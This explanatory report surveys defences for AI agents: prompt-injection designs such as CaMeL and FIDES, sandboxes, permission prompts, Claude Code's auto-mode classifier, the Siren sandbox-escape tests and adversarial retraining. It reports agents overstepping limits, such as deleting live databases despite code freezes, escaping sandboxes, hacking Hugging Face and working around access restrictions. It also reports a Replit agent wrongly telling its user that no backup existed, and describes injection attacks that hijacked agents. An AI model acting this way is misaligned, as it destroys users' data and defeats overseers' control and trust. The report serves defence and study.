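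The experiment also left out half of CaMeL, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any security policies rather than choose among the many possible ones. Their figures therefore measure the effect of separating the planner from the reader, but not the protection the tags provide or the extra refusals and questions that policies would cause. Without policies, CaMeL would have sent Dana's report to the false address.

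All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the way the agents passed text to each other. In a demonstration with three agents, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the entry as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions for the messaging agent, whose planner treated everything in those instructions as coming from the user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

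Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. To prevent it, they give each message between agents one field for instructions and another for data, and have the interpreter reject any instruction that includes a tool's output. No attacks succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's success rate on harmless tasks fell further, to 66.0%.

### Where planning in advance fails

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to write the program before anyone has seen the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs a second one and fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already has a step for that case. The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so someone has to document every tool. In some failures, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued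 running.

This is a serious limitation for Dana. Her first request was to go through her inbox and deal with anything routine, and what needs doing depends on what the emails say. A planner could write branches for invoices, meeting requests and newsletters, but it couldn't foresee everything. The branches also give outsiders some influence, because a stranger who can't add an action to the plan can still write an email that triggers an existing branch.

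CaMeL also runs significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which compared them on AgentDojo.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, a related system that lets the agent decide on its next step as it goes. FIDES is an experimental feature in a toolkit for building agents. It gives every piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. As the model reads, the software tracks the most restrictive labels so far and checks them before each tool runs.

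Microsoft's example is an agent that handles bug reports for a public software project. An attacker hides an instruction in a report, telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent can read the file, but everything it does from then on counts as private, so the software stops it from posting a public comment unless a person approves. The developer gave the agent file access so that it could quote source code in its replies, but the example labels every file as private, so those replies would need approval too. Microsoft acknowledges that its labels can be too conservative, because a single untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted.

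### Simpler designs

Some designs drop the interpreter and restrict the agent more bluntly. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses several from researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The researchers deliberately prevent their agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Red Hat describes a rule close to Willison's trifecta. An agent may read untrusted text, access sensitive systems, or change things and send data out, but it may not do all three. Dana could have an assistant that reads her mail and files but only writes drafts, which she sends herself. The rule is easy to understand and needs no special interpreter. It fails if someone mislabels a tool, or if an attacker gains control of text that used to be trustworthy. It also rules out the most convenient assistants, which do all three.

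Another design lets a model without privileges read the untrusted text and pass on only structured data, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list. An order to forward the salary file can't get through a field that accepts only dates. But a field that accepts email addresses would accept the attacker's, so this design alone wouldn't protect Dana's report. Red Hat adds that developers have to build the structure for each application, and that agents sometimes do worse because the conversion removes useful context.

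Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured what happens when several simpler protections work together. They added four to a system of six agents:

- signatures on messages, with a record of where each message came from
- a filter on everything that enters or leaves an agent
- fixed limits on the tools each agent can use
- a monitor that looks for unusual patterns of communication

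The overall success rate of injections fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the paper's results for the four categories of attack in the way that produces the 31.2% gives a final rate of about 3.2% instead, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

Paul and Nandy's test was small, covering one system for analysing financial documents and 14 types of attack, with 50 examples of each. They ran it on three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among them. They refined the attacks against the agents' original instructions but didn't adapt them to the new defences, and they say adaptive attackers might do better.

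The protections also differed in effectiveness. Attacks through hostile text in tool results, the closest match to Dana's case, succeeded 43% of the time without the new protections, 34% with only the limits on tools, and 9.5% with only the filter. The filter relies partly on a classifier, the kind of defence that Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the time, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. Signatures made no difference to these attacks. They reduced the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and in the case of the job applicants the coordinating agent really did send the harmful instruction.

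Although this average doesn't show it, the limits on tools prevented every attempt in the test to use a tool outside an agent's role, because the software doesn't give an agent access to other agents' tools. An attacker can still misuse the tools the agent does have.

### Policies that someone has to write

Tags only help if the policies that use them are right. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, admits that users have to specify the policies and keep them up to date. Dana might allow email to anyone in her contacts and forget that a former employee is still there. With strict rules, the assistant would ask her about every new address until she began approving them without looking. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself.

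The developer's defaults can fail in a similar way. FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and its output as public. An agent with one missing label will work normally, so the developer may not notice. Microsoft is asking its users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted, which would be safer but would block more actions until someone had labelled everything.

CaMeL's checks apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express policies that depend on the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent is about to disconnect the computer, after all the earlier work is done. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before anything runs and requests a corrected plan from the planner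 if it finds a violation. However, it can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops to check them.

### False content that breaks no rule

An attacker can sometimes do harm without making the assistant take a forbidden action. In the last row of the table on Dana's notes, someone had entered a false sales figure. CaMeL can record that the figure came from a file that outsiders can edit, but it can't check whether the figure is correct. If Dana asks for a summary, the assistant is allowed to write one, and it will include the false figure. OpenAI likewise says that Safe Url doesn't guarantee that a web page is truthful.

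Companies already use this kind of influence. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicked the button, the prompt told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The user may later get biased advice about health or money, even though nothing is stolen and no message goes to a stranger.

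A vendor could stop part of this by having the assistant ask the user before it stores anything from a link in its memory. That wouldn't help with a web page that makes false claims about a product, because the user asked the assistant to read and summarise the page. The quality of the answer then depends on how well the model judges its sources.

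## Sandboxes, permissions and checks on agents' actions

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, spent 12 days building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the agent deleted the app's live database. It then told him he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. According to the German technology site heise online, the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and he lost about 100 hours of work.

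Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and production, so a mistake during testing could destroy live data, and the code freeze was only an instruction to the model. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Over that weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that the agent would work on one while customers used the other. The Stack quotes Masad saying that Replit already had backups that could restore a whole project with one click, which contradicts what the agent had told Lemkin. Replit promised to improve the backups and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code, which Tom's Hardware describes as a way to enforce a code freeze.

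All of these repairs are external safeguards. Masad said that separating the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically", but that is true only while the agent cannot reach the production database. Someone eventually has to move finished changes there, and if the agent does it, that step needs its own safeguard.

A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and tried to fix the problem by deleting the company's database, which took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said at first that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

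The agent's instructions had told it not to do anything destructive or irreversible without explicit permission. As in Lemkin's case, neither the written rule nor any other safeguard stopped the command. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed Cursor and Claude, while many people online blamed him. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first. Such a confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model generates it afterwards in response to the question. Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether a backup existed, which is much easier to check.

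Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, and a count of accidents doesn't show how often agents cause them. AI vendors also see this behaviour in their own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the breaches its models had caused during cybersecurity tests.

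### Limits on files and networks

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Commands the agent runs can read files but can write only inside the project's folder, and they have no network access unless someone grants it. The operating system enforces these limits by checking which file or address a command is trying to reach, then allowing or refusing the attempt. It has no information about what the user wanted or why the agent chose the command, so no argument from the agent can change the result.

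These checks add very little delay. They also reduce interruptions, because users don't need to approve actions already confined to the sandbox. Anthropic found that permission requests fell by 84% when it introduced the sandbox.

The main drawback of a sandbox is the work of setting it up. Each new capability needs configuring, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer will fail until someone makes an exception. Exceptions also allow more than they appear to. An agent allowed to contact a website can use everything that site offers, including any function for uploading files.

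For Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, Anthropic chose a stronger barrier because its users are less likely to understand technical requests. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent can access only the folders the user selects, and passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent write to it but not delete from it. The second setting would prevent a repeat of the simplest kind of deletion, but an agent that can write to a file can usually still ruin its contents.

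Cowork's virtual machine takes longer to start than Claude Code's lighter sandbox. In the first version of Cowork, a failure during startup made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers also complained that the barrier containing the agent kept out the security software they use to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

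Keeping the production credentials out of the sandbox would have protected both Lemkin's database and Crane's, whatever the model did. But if Crane had wanted the agent to repair the live database, he would have had to give it access, and the sandbox could not have distinguished a repair from a deletion. The sandbox itself may also have flaws. Anthropic says the isolation software it adopted from others has been reliable and the weakest parts were those it built itself. It has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and warns that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

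### Asking the user first

Claude Code originally relied on its users' judgement. The agent could read files freely, but before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, the scaffold showed the user the proposed action and waited for approval. Users know what they meant, so they can reject a wrong command even if the operating system would allow it.

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built a software layer between a model and a business application. It offers the model only the actions the current user is allowed to take, checks each request before it has any effect, and prompts the user when a name could refer to several records or an action is sensitive. They compared this system with a version that had some protections switched off, using 25 tasks in a working application.

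| | Protections on | Some protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Changes to the wrong record that got past the application's own checks | 0 | 2 |

The application's ordinary permission checks caught most of the unsafe actions even without the new layer. They missed the two changes to the wrong record because the user was allowed to make such changes and the requests were correctly formed. Only asking the user could have caught those. The protected system also finished more tasks, because its specific error messages helped the model correct its requests. With the protections off, the model got generic errors and tried again, or reported success when nothing had happened. The test was small, and Sohail and Haider were evaluating their own design, but it shows that a safeguard doesn't always make an agent less useful.

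A permission request protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting a job. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are safe. Plans also invite more disagreement than single commands do, but the difference suggests that users think about plans and approve other requests without much thought.

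Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked on a coding task with the agent, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Their attention also declined over time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

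Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote. The gap is so large that correcting for these problems probably wouldn't reverse it for routine requests. The result is weaker evidence about someone who gets one question a week, about deleting a database, because the experiment suggests that people read more carefully when they have seen fewer requests.

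Approval also slows the work, because the agent does nothing until the user answers. If a user starts a long job and leaves for an hour's lunch, a request that arrives a minute later delays the job by almost an hour. Anthropic says that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which requires them to notice it in time.

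### Checking each action automatically

Auto mode replaces most of these questions with a classifier. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps in late October. The design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sends only some actions to the classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without this check, and so do edits inside the project's folder, because the user can review and undo them later. Narrow permissions the user granted earlier still apply, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands avoid the check.

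Everything else goes to the classifier before it runs. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again step by step, looking for a rule against the action, then for an exception, then for evidence that the user authorised this particular action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this deletion because the request was vague, the action is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

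When an action is blocked, the scaffold gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user, or stops the agent if it is running unattended.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't produce a persuasive excuse for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened, since they could contain hostile instructions. A separate probe screens that material and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection. The classifier performed better on real cases without the extra text, but it loses some useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't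 tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

Anthropic measured the errors of each stage on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives but also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because false positives accumulate over a long job. If an agent takes 200 actions and the errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. At 8.5%, the average would be 17 mistaken blocks.

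The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Each was a real action in which an agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for, as agents did at Replit and PocketOS. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

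Miss rates were lower in later tests on other material. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it protects. Anthropic had never seen some of the cases, so it had not simply fitted the classifier to the test examples.

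Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect people with riskier jobs preferring to approve each action themselves. A model judged how serious the harm was.

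The classifier uses extra computing for each action it checks, which Anthropic stopped charging for on most plans in August. In return, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Each miss therefore matters more, because the user may not look at the work for hours. Anthropic still recommends that users review risky changes to live systems themselves.

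An automatic check can be much stricter than auto mode. After the breaches in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic added a classifier that watches for models trying to leave a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A company can tolerate a test being stopped whenever something looks wrong, but few customers would accept such interruptions from an agent doing their work.

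### What the Siren results separate

On 24 November 2026 Anthropic published results from Siren, an evaluation of what agents do when their sandbox has a weakness. Siren gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the exact range as 21% to 32%.

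Siren separately measures how often a model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series.

Anthropic then tested several external safeguards, so its results allow an unusually clear division between the model and the protections around it.

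| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from Mythos 5 to the newest models | The test cases, with the usual product safeguards off | Unjustified use fell from 25.8% to 0.6–1.6% |
| The instructions, with clear written rules added | Each model's weights | Reaching outside fell by 68–96% |
| A check on each action (auto mode) | Actions already recorded | Auto mode blocked 96–100% of the cases of unjustified use |

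The first row shows an improvement in the models themselves, since they had no product safeguards, but the improvement is in what they do after reaching outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used outside material in 25.8% of cases, so it must have reached outside at least that often. That minimum is well within the newest models' range. For a company that wants its agents to stay inside the sandbox, the new models are therefore less reassuring than the fall to 1.6% suggests.

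Written rules did much more to keep the models inside. They cut the rate at which models reached outside by 68% to 96%, so a model that did so in 30% of cases would do so in roughly 1% to 10% with the rules. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the rate fell to about 2% or less for the newest models. Only products that include the rules get this improvement, and Crane's agent deleted the database despite having a written rule.

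The figure for the automatic check comes from replays of past actions, reported in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026). A replay shows whether the classifier would have blocked an action, but not what the agent would have tried next. If auto mode blocked 96% of Mythos 5's unjustified uses in practice, about 1% of cases would still end in an unjustified use. The newest models do about as well with no check, so a figure for the finished product alone would not show whether the low rate came from the model or the check.

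When Anthropic combined the rules and auto mode with a tool for reporting weaknesses, unjustified use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. This result can't be credited to any one part of the system. Anthropic also warns that Siren's rates don't predict how often agents leave their sandboxes in real use, and that none of these measures replaces repairing the sandbox.

Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that the company's researchers suspect that examples in supervised training and exercises in reinforcement learning helped by teaching the models to respect boundaries, but that other causes remain unclear. A vendor that doesn't know what caused an improvement can't be confident that it will carry over to the next model.

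The newer models may also have noticed that Siren was a test. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself raised this possibility. In the company's wider audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed signs inside the network that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published hardly anything on how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

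*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick outside experiment on a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2, which shares its weights with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

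OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its behaviour, while naming the wrong purpose made its behaviour worse. A model that suspects a test may therefore act more or less safely, depending on what it thinks the test measures. To find out how much of the fall from 25.8% would carry over to ordinary work, Anthropic would need to compare Siren's results with how the same models behave when they meet a similar weakness in real use.

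## Retraining the model and what it can and cannot repair

Anthropic couldn't say exactly which part of its training had lowered the rates in Siren. OpenAI has published more about how it retrains its models against one weakness, prompt injection. Outside researchers have tried similar methods on small models that anyone can download.

### Training on examples of the failure

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. The vendor collects cases where the model failed, pairs each with the answer it should have given, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Clinicians supplied this kind of material when they wrote ideal answers for OpenAI after the trouble with GPT-4o.

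An agent needs training examples that show whole series of actions. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce them for prompt injection. In Dana's case, the developer would run the assistant on a clean inbox and record its actions, then add the stranger's instruction to one of the emails and train the assistant to take the same actions anyway. The training penalty for each action is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that action with the injection present. The penalty is close to zero if the model would have taken the action despite the injection, and large if the injection has made the action unlikely. The developer also mixes in clean inboxes so that the assistant doesn't get worse at ordinary work.

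The recorded actions show only one route through the task. If the assistant takes a different first step in real use, it has no example of how to continue. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the agent act for itself and scoring the result. He and colleagues test a simple score in which each part is either 1 or 0:

reward = (user's task completed) × (1 − attacker's task completed)

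Dana's assistant scores 1 only if it handles her mail without forwarding the salary file. It scores 0 if it forwards the file or refuses to touch the inbox at all. These two failures need opposite corrections, but they receive the same score.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI's rules rank instructions by their source, but writing down the ranking doesn't ensure that a model follows it. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), many safety problems arise when a model fails to prioritize the most trusted instructions.

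To teach the ranking, a developer can start with a request that has several parts, such as a thank-you letter, in French, of under a hundred words. The developer puts one part in the system prompt and the others in the user's message, then trains the model to write a letter that satisfies them all. The model learns from such examples to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. When instructions conflict, the developer trains the model to answer as if the lower-ranked one weren't there. The developer uses other models to write many of the conflicting instructions, so that the training includes attacks as well as honest misunderstandings.

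OpenAI's early version of this training used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In March 2026 the company released IH-Challenge, a dataset for teaching the ranking through reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the small model GPT-5-Mini on it, generating new attacks during training. The model's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of general ability. Following the ranking is still only a learned tendency, so any particular message may get past it, whereas CaMeL's tags apply regardless of what the message says.

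### How OpenAI hardens its browser agent

In adversarial training, the developer searches for attacks that work on the current model, trains the model to resist them, and searches again. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this loop for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The model writes injections meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending an email or moving money. The attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It then revises the draft and can repeat this several times. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside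 attackers. Some of the attacks it found took tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

In one test, the attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while working on that task, sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply.

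OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to ignore the planted instructions and stick to the user's request, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. It also studies the attack records to find improvements outside the model, such as better monitoring. By 22 December 2025, all Atlas users had a retrained agent with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI retests each new version by continuing to run the automated attacker against it.

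OpenAI published no success rates from before and after that update. It changed the model and the safeguards together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The company compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, which is almost exactly what Dana asked for.

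By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which it introduced in *GPT‑Red* (2026). The company trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a prompt injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

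GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases when tested on scenarios that were not part of its training, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

The clearest figures from before and after retraining are for "Fake Chain-of-Thought", a type of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differ in other ways too, but OpenAI had trained every model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the training probably explains most of the drop. Even so, a success rate of up to 10% is high for an attack OpenAI already knew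 about.

### What the GPT-6 scores mean

Most people who use GPT-6 use Sol, the version for paying ChatGPT users, or Luna, the version for free ones. OpenAI released both in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes their safety tests. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports the scores for prompt injection. Direct attacks come from the user and indirect ones from outside content. The last two columns are calculated from the indirect scores.

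| Model | Direct attacks withstood | Indirect attacks withstood | Chance that at least one of 10 indirect attacks succeeds | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% | 32% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% | 35% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% | 2% | 19% |

A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of the attacks succeeded. If attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.9713ⁿ. An attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Sol after about 24 attacks, and against Astra after about 330.

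The score applies only to attacks, so ten thousand ordinary emails would produce no failures of this kind. GPT-Red also writes better attacks than most strangers would. But a real attacker can learn from each failed attempt, and one who sends the same email to thousands of people needs only a few of their assistants to obey it.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which is doubtful. It predicts a 44% chance that at least one of fifteen tries would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 3% chance against Astra. Gray Swan's estimates for fifteen tries, from a different set of attacks, were 27.0% and 8.5%. The calculation is therefore a good reason not to read 97% as "safe", but it is a poor forecast for any particular product.

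Sol and Luna reportedly use the safety improvements that OpenAI developed for Astra. Yet Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra on indirect attacks, assuming OpenAI didn't change the test between September and October. The same training methods can evidently work much better in one model than in another, so a vendor has to test each model separately.

OpenAI also tested Astra in "dots", its always-on agents. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks out of 16,600, although Astra's ordinary failure rate would predict about 35. Some of that difference may come from outside the weights, because dots follow special instructions on when to ask the user. The attacks may also have been easier than those in the main test.

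### Agents that stopped taking the forbidden shortcut

Retraining has also reduced misbehaviour that no attacker provoked. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on difficult hacking exercises. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same.

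OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to extract a hidden text. The company put a second hidden text in the software that ran the test, where the agent shouldn't look. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none. Astra also solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

Both models ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, so external protection can't explain the difference. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. So the result is better evidence of a general change in behaviour than a low failure rate against GPT-Red, whose attacks were part of Astra's training. But the test covers only two decoys in unusually hard exercises, and OpenAI warns that zero attacks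 in this test doesn't mean Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

Another of OpenAI's tests supports that caution. Agents doing office work ran into a restriction, such as an "access denied" error, and were supposed to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. Training had removed most of this behaviour, but not all of it. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra hadn't been trained on it.

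### More attacks but few new tricks

He and colleagues found that retraining a model on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They retrained each model on the successful attacks from each tool, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They then tested the retrained agents against three unfamiliar attack methods in 40 tasks and reported the success rate of whichever method worked best. They also measured how many of 97 harmless tasks each agent completed.

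| Model and training | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Harmless tasks completed before training | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
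| Llama, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

In three of the four comparisons, agents trained on PISmith's attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith had found more successful attacks against Qwen (7,132, compared with 4,282).

He and colleagues think the tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn high rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their tool satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist only a few tricks.

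Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the largest gap was on Qwen, where 19 tasks were hijacked after training on the larger collection and 11 after training on the smaller one. Zorz also notes that simple attacks had already broken all 40 tasks on an unprotected Qwen, so even the larger collection probably left it safer than no training would have. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. On Llama the two tools found almost the same number of attacks, 1,783 and 1,671, so the Llama results hardly test whether more attacks help. The experiment gives vendors good reason not to judge their training by the number of attacks in it, though it only weakly supports the claim that larger collections do harm.

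PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, rewards new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the software builds a dictionary of the tricks found so far. Another model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explains a new attack. The attacking model gets an extra reward:

extra reward = (attack succeeded) × (1 − how well known tricks explain it)

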